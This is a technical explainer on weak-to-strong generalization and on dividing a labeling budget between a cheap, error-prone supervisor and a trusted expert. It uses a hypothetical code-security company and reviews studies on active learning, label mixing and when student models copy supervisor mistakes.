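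Two problems could prevent this from working for the code company. A program with both flaws also fits the rule "has an exposed password", so the student could match the label without using the multiplication. The method for finding overlap also assumes that the supervisor is unsure about hard-only examples, but the novice confidently approves programs with overflows. Step one would therefore leave these programs out of the hard-only group, and step two could then treat their wrong labels as reliable.

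### Asking a supervisor who may be wrong

This confidence causes trouble for active learning in general. The company most needs to distinguish the intended concept from imitation of the novice, and the two differ on exactly the programs the novice gets wrong. If the novice is wrong on one program in ten, the novice's verdict on a random program has a 10% chance of being wrong, but the verdict on a program where the two differ is certain to be wrong. The single label that was enough in the earlier example would now eliminate the intended rule and keep the imitation.

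Uncertainty sampling has a milder version of the same problem, since programs that confuse the model may also confuse the novice. Tamkin and colleagues warn that their method needs relatively noise-free labels. Random selection at least keeps the novice's error rate at 10%.

Zhang and Chaudhuri propose deciding for each query whether to ask a weak labeler or a trusted one, such as a medical resident or a physician labeling images. The developers first collect both people's labels on some images and train a second model, the difference classifier, to predict where the two disagree. They then ask the physician about the images where the classifier predicts disagreement and the resident about the others.

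If the difference classifier wrongly predicts a disagreement, the developers waste some of the physician's time. Missing a disagreement is much worse, because the resident's error goes into the training data as a correct label, and collecting more data the same way doesn't remove the bias. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore train the difference classifier to miss very few disagreements, even if it sends more images to the physician. They also train it only on images where the candidate models still differ, because the developers won't query any others. If those images make up 5% of the pool, this takes roughly a twentieth of the labels that training on the whole pool would.

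The savings depend on the resident being right about some of the images still in dispute. In the worst case, the method needs about as many of the physician's labels as active learning without the resident. Its formal guarantee requires thousands of trusted labels even in simple cases, so a company with 50 can use the idea but can't rely on the guarantee. *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler* (Chen, 2022) removes the need for a classifier that can predict the weak labeler's errors well. Its method tests the weak labels' quality as it runs, and it reduced the number of labels needed on a set of corrupted handwritten digits.

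In a simple version, the code company would start with programs that the novice confidently approved but the pretrained model flags. It should make this comparison before fine-tuning the model on the novice's verdicts, because a model trained to imitate the novice would approve the same programs. The expert then labels a sample of these disputed programs. If the novice is wrong about most of those with unchecked multiplications, the company should send all such programs to the expert or leave them out of the training data. For testing, it also needs the expert's verdicts on a random sample of programs, since disputed programs would give a misleading error rate for ordinary code.

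Letting the novice abstain helps when the novice knows which cases are difficult. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (2016) analyzes a labeler who abstains more often the closer an example is to the boundary between two classes. A learner can then use the pattern of abstentions to locate the boundary, even if the labels near it are too noisy to use. The novice should therefore have an "unsure" option, and the company should record how often the novice uses it for each kind of program. But this won't catch the overflow, because the novice approves it with confidence.

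For that error, the novice needs a trusted verdict to follow or an easier question to answer. Running the program on an input that the model supplies can show whether the model already has the ability, and it can also help the novice. If a tool reports that the program wrote outside the reserved memory during the run, the novice only has to read the report. The report shows that the program has a flaw, though the expert may still have to decide whether an attacker could exploit it. The novice shouldn't label a program safe just because the model found no input that exposes a flaw.

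## Dividing a budget between cheap labels and accurate ones

The code company can spend its budget on 50 verdicts from the expert, 5,000 from the novice, or a mix. With a mix, the model might learn what the task is from the novice's verdicts, and the expert's might then correct the mistakes. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) measured when a mix is worth buying.

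The experiments used seven sets of yes-or-no questions on common sense, reading comprehension, science and grammar. The weak supervisor was Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, fine-tuned on 8,000 correct labels for each task. The strong student, Llama-3 8B, trained first on weak labels and then on trusted labels for different examples. In each stage, some labels were set aside to decide when to stop training, and these counted towards the budget.

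A trusted label cost one unit and a weak label usually cost a tenth of a unit. The weak label's price excluded the 8,000 correct labels used to train the weak supervisor. This makes sense if the supervisor represents a novice who already has some training, but a company that had to build its own weak model would pay more.

### Three regimes

On average across five tasks, buying only weak labels worked best for budgets up to 64 units, a mix of weak and trusted labels worked best at 256 to 512 units, and buying only trusted labels worked best from 1,024 units.

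With 64 units, the choice is between 64 trusted labels and 640 weak ones. Sixty-four labels are too few to train this student well, while 640 weak labels improve it because most are correct. With 256 units, the budget covers so many weak labels that more would add little, because they repeat the supervisor's mistakes. Trusted labels then add more per unit, but training on them alone requires a larger budget, such as 1,024 units.

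Random mistakes would probably not produce these switches. A label that is wrong 20% of the time at random carries at most 0.28 bits, so ten of them carry up to 2.8 bits, compared with 1 bit for a trusted label at the same price. This comparison doesn't depend on the budget, so weak labels would always be the better buy. Systematic mistakes, however, limit what a model can learn from weak labels, no matter how many the company buys.

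Mallen and Belrose also compared several training methods on three of the tasks. The table shows the best accuracy each method reached at each budget, with weak labels priced at a tenth of a unit each.

| Method | 17 units | 65 units | 257 units | 1,025 units | 4,097 units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-stage fine-tuning | 60% | 70% | 77% | 82% | 87% |
| Two-stage, with two examples in each prompt | 63% | 75% | 77% | 84% | 88% |
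| Two-stage, with uncertainty sampling | 60% | 70% | 79% | 82% | 87% |
| Two-stage, with a term rewarding confidence | 59% | 69% | 76% | 82% | 86% |
| Examples in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| *Best share of weak labels, plain two-stage* | 100% | 100% | 90% | 30% | 0% |

Most of these figures varied by 1 to 3 points between training runs, so many of the differences are too small to trust. The clearest gain came from adding two weakly labeled examples to each prompt during fine-tuning, which raised accuracy by 5 points at 65 units. In a separate comparison, the quality of the labels used for fine-tuning mattered a lot, but the quality of the examples in the prompt hardly mattered. Fine-tuning may teach the model how far to rely on the examples in its prompt. Bodner's tests showed that without fine-tuning, wrong labels in a prompt can do real harm.

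Uncertainty sampling used the trusted labels on examples the student was unsure about after the first stage. It gained 2 points at 257 units and nothing at the other budgets. The expert also has to wait for the first stage to finish. For the code company, this method could miss the overflows, because a model trained on the novice's verdicts may confidently approve them.

### What 257 units buy

The best split at 257 units was 90% weak labels, but this is a share of the labels and not of the money. If a share $f$ of the labels is weak and each weak label costs $c$, a budget $B$ buys

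$$n = \frac{B}{fc + (1-f)}$$

labels in total. Here that is 257 / (0.09 + 0.1), or about 1,353 labels, of which 1,217 are weak and 135 are trusted. The weak labels cost about 122 units and the trusted ones 135, so the money is split almost evenly.

The mix scored 77%, while spending all 257 units on trusted labels scored at most 63%. That upper limit comes from the case where weak labels cost half a unit, in which no way of spending 257 units took plain two-stage fine-tuning above 63%. Buying only trusted labels was one of the options, and its result doesn't depend on the price of weak labels.

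At a budget of 1,025 units, the mix hardly mattered. The best split was 30% weak labels, or about 421 weak and 983 trusted, with weak labels taking only 4% of the budget. It scored 82%, compared with 80% for trusted labels alone, a gap no larger than the variation between runs. This explains how the five-task average can favor trusted labels alone at about the same budget.

Mallen and Belrose used some of the 135 trusted labels to decide when to stop training, which left fewer than 135 for training the student. A developer who fixed the length of training in advance could train on all of them, but would risk stopping at the wrong point. Mallen and Belrose also found the best split by comparing scores on correctly labeled test questions. A company without such a test set has to choose its split in advance and will often do a little worse.

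### What moves the split

Trusted labels become the better purchase as weak labels get more expensive. When each weak label cost half a unit, every fine-tuning method did best with only trusted labels at budgets of 1,025 units and above. With two examples in each prompt, trusted labels alone were already best at 257 units, scoring 73%, although that score varied by 10 points between runs. When each weak label cost a hundredth of a unit, plain fine-tuning needed 17 units of weak labels to reach 70%, compared with 65 units when each cost a tenth.

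Better weak labels also reduce the need for trusted ones. When Mallen and Belrose used a supervisor with 4 billion parameters, weak labels did better on their own, and mixing them with trusted labels had less of an advantage.

Larger students need fewer trusted labels. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, 256 or even 1,024 trusted labels did not reliably bring out the knowledge stored in Llama-3 8B, but they brought out most of the knowledge stored in the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten trusted labels, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts. Mallen and Belrose therefore found no budget at which it was worth buying weak labels for GPT-4o-mini. The weak labels were 70.2% accurate here.

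The ten labels may have taught GPT-4o-mini very little. OpenAI had already trained it to answer questions, and it answered with its existing "Yes" and "No" outputs, whereas the Llama models had to learn a new output layer. But all these models are now old, and a current one would probably need few trusted labels on a task it already understands. So the boundaries at 64 and 1,024 units are a poor guide to what the code company should spend, though the order of the regimes is more likely to carry over.

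Even that is uncertain for harder work. All the tasks had yes-or-no answers, and the models' pretraining data probably included similar questions. The benchmarks also contain too many errors to show which split is best for a model that must be right more than 99% of the time. Mallen and Belrose suggest that trusted labels could matter more at that level of accuracy because they settle the edge cases, or could matter less if the model already represents the task clearly.

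### Why the trusted labels come last

An earlier test by Burns and colleagues suggests what the weak labels contribute in the first stage. They froze a pretrained model and fitted a linear classifier to its final internal features. The classifier computes a weighted sum of those features, so it can use only what the model already represents in a simple form. Trained on correct labels, it averaged 72% accuracy over a set of language tasks, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.

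Burns and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on weak labels first, froze it, and fitted the classifier with correct labels. Accuracy rose to 78%, which closes 60% of the gap and is clearly better than fine-tuning on weak labels alone. Training on partly wrong labels had made the correct answer easier to read from the model's features, even though the model's own answers still contained many of the supervisor's mistakes. They connect this with earlier work on misleading cues, in which networks trained on biased labels gave biased answers but represented the intended concept well.

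If this holds for the code company, training on the novice's 5,000 verdicts could make "exploitable" a prominent feature inside the model. The expert's verdicts would then only have to connect that feature to the output, which should take far fewer labels than building it. This is also a reason to use the expert's verdicts last, since training on the novice's last would pull the output back towards the novice's mistakes. But neither experiment tried the reverse order, so the evidence for this order is indirect.

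The linear classifier's result also doesn't show that 50 correct labels would be enough. A large model has thousands of internal features, so many different sets of weights would fit 50 labels perfectly.

Theory supports combining the two kinds of label under some conditions. Li and Cai show that, for students that learn linearly, weak supervisors plus a few correct labels can beat every method that uses the correct labels alone. This happens when there are few correct labels relative to the number of independent features the answer depends on, and when some weighted combination of the supervisors captures most of the answer. The novice does not meet the second condition for overflows. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, estimating a statistic from true labels and cheaper comparisons between two AI answers. Some true labels are always necessary,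 because without them the estimate may stay wrong however much data there is. The comparisons are worth buying only if they give enough information for their price.

### Preference data and written answers

Developers face the same choice when they collect preferences between two answers, but simply adding a few accurate labels to a large set of weak ones can achieve very little. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose the better of two texts and trained a reward model, which scores texts, on those choices. They then looked for pairs where the reward model's scores contradicted GPT-4o's label or only weakly supported it. People labeled a selection of those pairs, and the team retrained the reward model and repeated the process.

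With human labels on 6% of a set of chatbot replies, the reward model's agreement with human preferences rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. On summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels on 7%. The method chose which pairs humans labeled, and the same number of human labels on random pairs gave only a small improvement. It also dropped doubtful AI labels and repeated each human label four times in the training data. After five rounds, accuracy on the replies was 87.7% with those two steps and 75.8% without them.

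This result does not contradict the finding by Oh and colleagues that random choice is hard to beat for preference labels. Their method selected pairs expected to be informative, while Xu and colleagues looked for labels that were probably wrong. The result does suggest a risk for the code company. If it mixes 50 expert verdicts with 5,000 from the novice in one training set, the novice's mistakes will outnumber the expert's corrections. Training on the expert's verdicts in a separate, later stage avoids this, and repeating them might too.

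Trusted labels can also be used to train a filter for the weak ones. *Trust Functions* describes a small network that uses the weak supervisor's internal activations to predict whether its label is correct. After training on one set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, the network selected weak labels on other sets. On average, 98% of the labels it kept were correct. A 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 model scored 80.9% when trained on the selected labels, compared with 74.7% when trained on randomly selected weak labels and 81.2% when trained on correct labels.

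The filter transferred well to new questions in the same format but less well to different kinds of task. Nobody can read a novice's activations, but the company could train a difference classifier like Zhang and Chaudhuri's on public programs, once the novice had labeled them too.

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, found that mixing human and AI preference data usually did not help. They trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on preference data from people, at an estimated $1.30 per pair, or from AI models, at about one cent per pair for helpfulness. An AI judge compared each trained model's answers with reference answers. At every budget up to $1,000, the AI data did at least as well as the human data. At $13,000, human data did better on helpfulness for two of the three models, but never on summaries.

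The team also tried mixtures that spent 95 to 99% of $13,000 on human data. Nearly all did worse than the better source alone. For Llama-3.1 8B on summaries, the judge preferred the model's answer 52 to 56% of the time with a mixture, 59% with human data alone and 72% with AI data alone. Each mixture combined both kinds of data in one training run, so the experiment did not test training on weak labels first and trusted ones afterwards.

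Training on human labels could also make a model worse. Training on preferences inferred from Reddit votes did this to all three models. Carefully collected labels could also do damage in small amounts. Qwen-2.5 7B's summaries were preferred 41% of the time before training. That rate fell to 20% after training on 230 human examples and recovered to 42% only after 6,000. The first examples may have disturbed an ability the model already had. The company should therefore compare any fine-tuned model with the original, even when an expert supplied every label.

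Mixing worked better on tasks with definite answers. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) fine-tuned models to check claims and answer questions about a text, replacing human-written examples with ones from GPT-3.5. Replacing up to 90% usually hurt performance only a little, but replacing the last 10% hurt it much more. Adding just 125 human examples to a training set of 5,000 reliably improved performance over AI examples alone.

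Ashok and May also estimated how many extra AI examples would match the gain from 200 human ones. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, it took about 17,700 on average, so a human example would be worth buying at up to 88 times the price of an AI one. On a fact-checking set, it took about 1,200 on average, so the limit was six times the price. A company can't take its limit from another task, but it can estimate its own from a pilot.

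For written answers, the expensive data may have to come first. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) divided budgets between demonstrations, which are complete example answers, and preferences between two answers. Below 1,000 examples, buying only demonstrations worked best. Larger budgets favored preferences, and 5,000 examples with a quarter of them demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters. But on school mathematics, preferences without demonstrations helped little, because the model often answered without working through the steps. Starting with demonstrations, using less than 10% of the budget, improved results by 15 to 20%.

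If the code company wants written security reviews, the expert should therefore write a few before the novice starts comparing the model's attempts. If it only wants verdicts, the novice can label first. The novice's labels cost a hundredth as much as the expert's, so buying 1,000 of them would cut the number of expert verdicts the company can afford from 50 to 40. At that price, Mallen and Belrose's results favor using only weak labels when the budget is small, but a rare mistake like the overflow would barely change average scores. The company can first try several splits on public programs and score the programs with overflows separately.

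## When more labels teach the supervisor's mistakes

The novice's labels are cheap, so the code company may want all 5,000. With each extra label, the model learns more about what a security hole is, but it also learns more of the novice's mistakes. A model trained on 500 of the labels might therefore be better than one trained on all 5,000.

Whether a small set of labels limits imitation of the novice supervisor's mistakes depends mainly on how easily the model can predict them. If they are hard to predict, a small set helps, because the model learns the intended concept first. If they are easy to predict, the model can learn to imitate them from a small set too. A shortage of trusted labels then makes the problem worse, because little else in the data contradicts the mistakes.

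### Signs of imitation in the 2023 experiment

In Burns and colleagues' experiments, student models that were much stronger than their supervisors could start to lose accuracy within their first pass over the weak labels. With smaller gaps, accuracy typically rose throughout. The students that lost accuracy during the first pass had not yet seen any label twice, so they were probably learning a general pattern in the supervisor's mistakes rather than memorizing particular examples.

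To measure how much this hurt performance, the team picked the moment in training when accuracy on correct labels was highest. On the language tasks, PGR was 15 percentage points higher at that moment than at the end of training. Stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels gave a PGR 10 points lower than stopping by correct labels. On reward modeling, stopping by correct labels raised PGR by about 5 points. These gains may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy measurements is partly luck. The method also needs correct labels, so the code company would have to use some of the expert's verdicts for it.

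Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer to test questions. This agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is only possible if the two share some mistakes. Suppose the novice judges 90 of 100 programs correctly and the student agrees with the novice on 96. At most 90 of those shared verdicts can be correct, so the student repeats at least 6 of the novice's 10 mistakes.

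Larger students agreed less with the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. This is surprising because they were all trained to match the same labels, and the larger ones had more capacity to do so.

However, a student can make the same mistake as its supervisor without copying it. Some questions are hard for both models, and if both get a yes-or-no question wrong, they must have given the same answer. Larger students might share fewer of the supervisor's mistakes simply because they make fewer mistakes.

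Researchers can check how many of a student's mistakes come from its supervisor's labels by training the same student on correct labels and seeing which mistakes remain. Suppose the novice supervisor is wrong about 500 test programs. The student trained on the novice's labels repeats 300 of these mistakes, but when trained on correct labels it still gets 200 of the same 500 programs wrong. The novice's labels then account for only about 100 extra mistakes. The agreement results from 2023 do not include this comparison.

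Lack of ability can't explain all the shared mistakes, though. A student whose accuracy falls during training was giving better answers earlier in the same run. Training the same model with the confidence term also reduced its agreement with the supervisor's mistakes. The weak labels therefore caused some of the shared mistakes, but it isn't clear how many.

### Mistakes the student can predict

The supervisor's error rate alone is a poor predictor of how many of its mistakes a student will copy. Burns and colleagues showed this with simple classifiers that answered a set of science questions using one model's internal features. The supervisor used some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could in principle reproduce every answer the supervisor gave. The student hardly improved on its supervisor.

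The team then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones and flipped enough of them at random to match the supervisor's error rate. The student was much more accurate than these labels. In a third test, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, because it averaged out the random mistakes and kept the predictable ones. If the code company's student behaves the same way, it will mostly avoid the novice's slips of attention but will still approve the overflows that the novice approved.

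Burns and colleagues found the same dependence on error structure when they fine-tuned whole models on language tasks. They made several sets of labels with equal error rates but put the mistakes in different places:

- on random examples
- on the longest examples, or the shortest
- on the examples that a student trained on correct labels was least sure about
- on the examples that such a student got right with the most confidence

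The students' performance varied widely between these sets. When the mistakes were on the longest examples, students learned to copy them much faster than they copied a real weak model's mistakes. With random mistakes, students often kept improving throughout training.

In the most extreme test, the team added the supervisor's verdict to every question as a remark, so the student could match the training labels just by repeating it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original questions to 0.002.

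The code company could accidentally create a milder version of this problem. If the training files include the novice's review comments, the model can read the verdict from the comments without examining the program. Even a reviewer's name could help the model predict that reviewer's mistakes. The company should remove both the comments and the names before training.

Burns and colleagues tried four standard methods against overfitting, and none gave a significant improvement: stronger penalties on large weights, randomly switching off parts of the network, training only a small adapter, and adding random noise to the weak labels. Keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helped when about 60% of the labels were right, but not when 70 to 80% were. The team points out that its students were poor at copying their supervisors anyway, and that such penalties could matter more for a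 model that copies well.

### An illustration of the imitation threshold

A calculation for an idealized learner shows how the number of labels, their error rate and the predictability of the mistakes interact. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose the learner compares two explanations for the novice's labels. One is that the labels follow the truth, with random mistakes at a rate $e$. The other, imitation, is that they follow the novice's own rule, which predicts every label, including the wrong ones. The learner initially treats imitation as $K$ bits less likely than truth with random mistakes, or about 1,000 times less likely at $K = 10$.

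Suppose $e$ is 10%. When the novice is right, the truth explanation gave the label a probability of 90% and imitation gave it 100%, so imitation gains 0.15 bits. When the novice is wrong, the truth explanation gave the label only 10%, so imitation gains 3.3 bits. The average gain per label is 0.47 bits, which is the binary entropy $H(e)$ from the earlier count of labels. Imitation therefore takes the lead after about

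$$n = \frac{K}{H(e)}$$

labels. That is 213 labels at $K = 100$ but only 21 at $K = 10$.

The learner also needs enough labels to identify the intended rule, which took at least 19 labels with 1,024 candidate rules and a 10% error rate. The usable range lies between that minimum and the point where more labels start to teach the supervisor's mistakes.

| Error rate | Labels needed to identify the rule | Imitation leads after, at K = 10 | Imitation leads after, at K = 100 |
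| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 11 | 124 | 1,238 |
| 10% | 19 | 21 | 213 |
| 20% | 36 | 14 | 139 |
| 30% | 85 | 11 | 113 |

At $K = 10$ and a 10% error rate, the usable range is only 19 to 21 labels. At 20%, no number of the novice's labels works, because the learner needs at least 36 to identify the rule but starts to favor imitating the novice after 14. In this example, the range disappears at an error rate of about 11% if $K$ is 10 and about 32% if $K$ is 100. More accurate labels widen the range, because the learner needs fewer of them and can safely use more.

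The value of $K$ depends on how easily the model can predict this supervisor. When the question already contains the supervisor's answer, $K$ is close to zero or even negative, and imitation may lead from the start. $K$ is small when the mistakes depend on length. It is probably large when they come from a small neural network, because predicting them could require describing much of that network. Random mistakes follow no rule, so imitation would have to list them one by one. The list grows as fast as the advantage it brings, so imitation never takes the lead.

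$K$ could be much smaller for a human novice than for a small network, because a novice's mistakes can have a short description, such as "this reviewer doesn't know that multiplication can overflow."

The learner can also copy only some of the novice's mistakes. Suppose 5% of programs contain an overflow that the novice calls safe, and the novice makes random mistakes on another 5%. The learner could keep the intended rule but add one exception: programs with an unchecked multiplication count as safe. The exception saves about 0.19 bits per label. If the rule with the exception starts 10 bits behind the intended rule, it overtakes the intended rule after about 54 labels. With 5,000 labels, it would do so even from 900 bits behind. The resulting model would be right on 95% of programs, compared with the novice's 90%, but would miss every overflow.

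Trusted labels on the disputed programs are evidence against imitation. Suppose the imitation rule allows a 1% chance that a label departs from what the novice would say. A correct verdict on a program the novice gets wrong then counts against imitation by about 6.5 bits, which cancels about 14 of the novice's labels. If all 50 of the expert's verdicts were on such programs, they would cancel about 700 of the novice's labels, but the same training set contains 5,000.

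Students in the 2023 experiment often beat their supervisors after training on large sets of weak labels, even though this calculation would favor imitation by about 7,200 bits for 10,000 yes-or-no labels with a 20% error rate. Either a small model's mistakes are very hard to describe, or training finds the imitation rule much more slowly than an ideal learner would. The calculation is therefore a poor way to choose how many labels to use, but it shows why no single number is safe for every supervisor.

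### What theory proves about copying

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives one reason why a student might not copy every mistake its supervisor makes. Suppose the student tends to give similar inputs, or neighbors, the same answer. If most neighbors of a wrongly labeled example have correct labels, the student can't fit the wrong label without also getting some of those neighbors wrong, so training it to match the labels as well as possible leads it to correct the mistake. The proof requires wrongly labeled examples to have enough correctly labeled neighbors, a condition called expansion, and the supervisor to be right more often than wrong within each class.

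Their example is a crude rule that marks any text containing "incredible" as positive and any text containing "horrible" as negative. A student that only counts words can match the rule perfectly by weighting those two words, and it learns nothing else. A student that uses the features of a pretrained sentence model does better than the rule. It even performs reasonably on texts the rule left unlabeled because they contain neither word. Both students learn from the same labels, so the difference comes from how they represent the text.

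The code company can't rely much on this argument for overflows. If the closest neighbors of a program with an overflow are rewritten versions of the same program, the novice will have approved all of them, and no nearby label will correct the mistake. The argument works only if the model treats an overflow as similar to other memory errors that the novice does catch. The model may have learned that similarity in pretraining, but the company would have to test whether it did.

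Another explanation is that the student learns the correct answers before the supervisor's mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) analyze networks in which the lower layer is random and fixed and only the top layer trains. The student has many more units than its supervisor, and it first learns the directions in which the inputs vary most. If the true answer depends on those directions and much of the supervisor's error lies in others, a student that stops training early learns the answer without most of the error, while one that trains to the end reproduces its supervisor, including the mistakes.

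Medvedev and colleagues also prove that, in networks of this kind, if the supervisor is as accurate as its size allows, the student's error can't fall below roughly the square of the supervisor's. In one set of simulations, a supervisor with an error of 0.08 could produce a student with an error of about 0.007 if training stopped at the best time. The square of a large error is still fairly large, so early stopping can't make up for a very weak supervisor. It could also make the student worse at finding rare security holes, because training that ends before the student learns the supervisor's rare mistakes may also end before it learns to recognize those holes.

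Regularization, a penalty that keeps the model simple, can have a similar effect to stopping early. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) study ridge regression, which fits a linear model with a penalty on large weights. They prove that a student can compensate for a supervisor whose penalty was too weak. A student can also outperform its supervisor if the shape of its penalty suits the true answer better.

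Two papers from May 2026 bring in pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a model that has to find one hidden direction in high-dimensional data. From a random start, it fails even with correct labels. If pretraining has placed it close enough to the right direction, training on weak labels pulls it closer. The pull towards the truth weakens as the distance shrinks, while the supervisor's bias can push the model away with a force of up to $\phi$. The proof guarantees progress only while

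$$\text{distance to the truth} > \frac{\phi}{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ measures the strength of the pull. Beyond that point, more labels may bring no further gain. Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of checkpoints that developers had saved during the pretraining of two families of open language models, Pythia and OLMo. Early checkpoints could not outperform their weak supervisors. The ability appeared fairly abruptly as pretraining continued.

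*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* analyzes a related case, in which the strong model's pretraining has narrowed the concept down to a space of $s$ dimensions and training on weak labels then finds the exact direction. The number of examples this takes grows roughly as $s^{3/2}$, however many dimensions the inputs have. If $s$ is 100, that is about 1,000 examples, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Without that pretraining, the known lower limit grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions, so inputs with 10,000 dimensions would need at least about 10,000 examples, with the same factors left out.

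The guarantee holds only if the supervisor is already quite good, with an error of at most about $s^{-1/2}$, or 0.1 when $s$ is 100. More labels reduce the student's error in finding the direction, but only down to a floor that depends partly on the supervisor's error.

### Results that turn on the number of labels

Most of these analyses don't show what happens when only the number of labels changes. Zeinalpour and Najafi give the clearest analysis that does, training both supervisor and student to convergence without regularization. Their student can match its supervisor only along the directions that its training examples cover. With fewer labels than parameters, it therefore loses part of what the supervisor learned, and it tends to keep the directions in which the inputs vary most. If those directions contain more truth than error, the student outperforms its supervisor. If the inputs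 vary equally in every direction, the student loses truth and error in the same proportion and doesn't improve on the supervisor. Once there are as many labels as parameters, it copies the supervisor exactly.

Even 5,000 labels could be enough to reach that point, although a language model has billions of parameters. Fine-tuning for some tasks requires changing only a few hundred numbers, and the relevant limit could be much closer to that figure than to the full number of parameters.

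More labels can help the student in some linear models. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* that a student's error can shrink faster with more data than its supervisor's. In some cases the student improves at the best possible rate even though the supervisor doesn't improve with more data at all. Their models use a ridge penalty, and Zeinalpour and Najafi note that larger samples generally help in that setting once the penalty is well tuned.

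*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies data with misleading features, such as photographs in which most cows stand in pastures and a minority stand in a desert. The supervisor learns from one set of examples and then labels another set for the student. If the minority has the same share in both sets, enough weak labels always let the student beat its supervisor. If the shares differ, the student may not beat it even with unlimited labels. This can happen when the minority makes up 40% of the supervisor's examples and 10% of the student's, provided the two groups are different enough. More labels reduce the student's sampling error, but they don't remove the error caused by the mismatch.

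| Analysis | What keeps the student from copying every mistake | Does the number of weak labels vary? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lang and colleagues | Similar inputs get the same answer | No, the error bounds cover the whole population |
| Medvedev and colleagues | Early stopping | No, the supply is unlimited |
| Moniri and Hassani | A better penalty | The gain comes from the penalty, not the number |
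| Yao and colleagues | A good start from pretraining | Yes, but each label is also one training step |
| *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | A concept narrowed down in pretraining | Yes, but each label is also one training step |
| Wu and colleagues | A ridge penalty | Yes, and more can help greatly |
| Zeinalpour and Najafi | Too few labels to reproduce the supervisor | Yes, on its own |
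| Liu and colleagues | Features that differ from the supervisor's | Yes, on its own |

These results all concern simplified models, and none of them shows how many labels the code company needs. They explain why more labels can help or hurt. A student that can represent its supervisor's mistakes, and trains long enough without a penalty, will eventually copy them. If its features or training prevent that, more labels mostly reduce noise.

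### More labels or more training

In the 2023 experiment, the number of labels and the number of training steps rise together during the first pass, so the falling accuracy doesn't show that the students had too many labels.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* separates the two in an experiment with images of handwritten digits. Each image showed two digits, both even or both odd, and the task was to say which. To make some images hard, the researchers dimmed the digits 4 to 9 until they were almost invisible. They also surrounded the digits with random noise. A small network learned from 500 correct labels, then labeled between 500 and 2,500 new images to train a stronger network, the student. Every student trained for 300 steps, using its whole training set at each step.

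| Weak labels | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% | +2.4 |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% | +2.0 |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% | +0.8 |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% | +0.7 |

The student's advantage rose and then shrank, which fits the idea of a best range. But the results are averages of only five runs, and the students' accuracy typically varied by 1 to 4 points between runs, so the decline from 1,000 to 2,500 labels is only suggestive. The students also had no pretraining. In the paper's theory, students fail on small sets because they memorize noise in individual examples, so the poor result with 500 labels is probably not imitation in the usual sense.

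The same paper tracked students during training, using artificial data and a supervisor that was right about 85% of the time. With 2,000 weak labels, a student trained to the end still beat its supervisor. With 20,000, the student became almost perfect early in training. It then matched its training labels only about as often as the supervisor was right, so its answers differed from most of the wrong labels. Further training made it fit those labels too, and its test accuracy fell. In this case, the larger set was better as long as training stopped before the student fit the wrong labels.

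There is less evidence from language models. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) trained students to match a teacher model's predictions on between 8 billion and 512 billion tokens (pieces of text). Students larger than their teacher beat it only when the amount of data was limited. As the data grew, their error rose again and eventually matched the teacher's. This supports the idea, which the paper shares, that students given enough weak supervision end up copying it. The paper doesn't explain why they beat the teacher with less data.

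That threshold doesn't apply to a company with 5,000 verdicts. At each token, the teacher can pass on a probability for every possible next token, which contains far more information than a verdict of "safe" or "insecure". Training on more tokens also normally takes more steps, so the experiment may not separate the effect of more data from the effect of longer training.

Liu and colleagues varied the number of weak labels in simulations with misleading features. The student's advantage grew with more labels and never declined. This doesn't contradict the digit experiment, because the student's features in these simulations couldn't express all of the supervisor's mistakes, and stopping early would not have helped.

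They also tested pretrained image models on four sets of photographs, mainly varying the mix of examples. When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, students did better with more balanced photographs. When it had learned from unbalanced data, students improved on it if their photographs had the same imbalance, but the gain shrank as the photographs became more balanced. A balanced set contains more of the cases that this supervisor labels badly.

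The code company could run into the same problem. Suppose the novice learned mostly from Python programs and now labels a batch that is half C. Buying more of these labels would also add more of the novice's mistakes about C. The company might do better to have the novice label mostly Python programs and send more of the C programs to the expert, as long as the model still sees enough C to learn from.

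The company can find out whether it has too many labels or too much training by repeating its fine-tuning test on public programs. This time, it would train on the novice's labels and score programs with overflows separately. If the score on overflows falls as labels are added, the company should buy fewer labels. If the score falls only as training continues, the company can keep the labels and stop training earlier. A student trained on the correct labels would show which overflows the model misses because it lacks the ability to detect them.

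The public programs are also better than the expert's 50 verdicts for deciding when to stop training. If the model's true accuracy is 80%, its score on 50 random programs could easily fall between about 69% and 91%, so a drop of 5 points during training would be hard to see.

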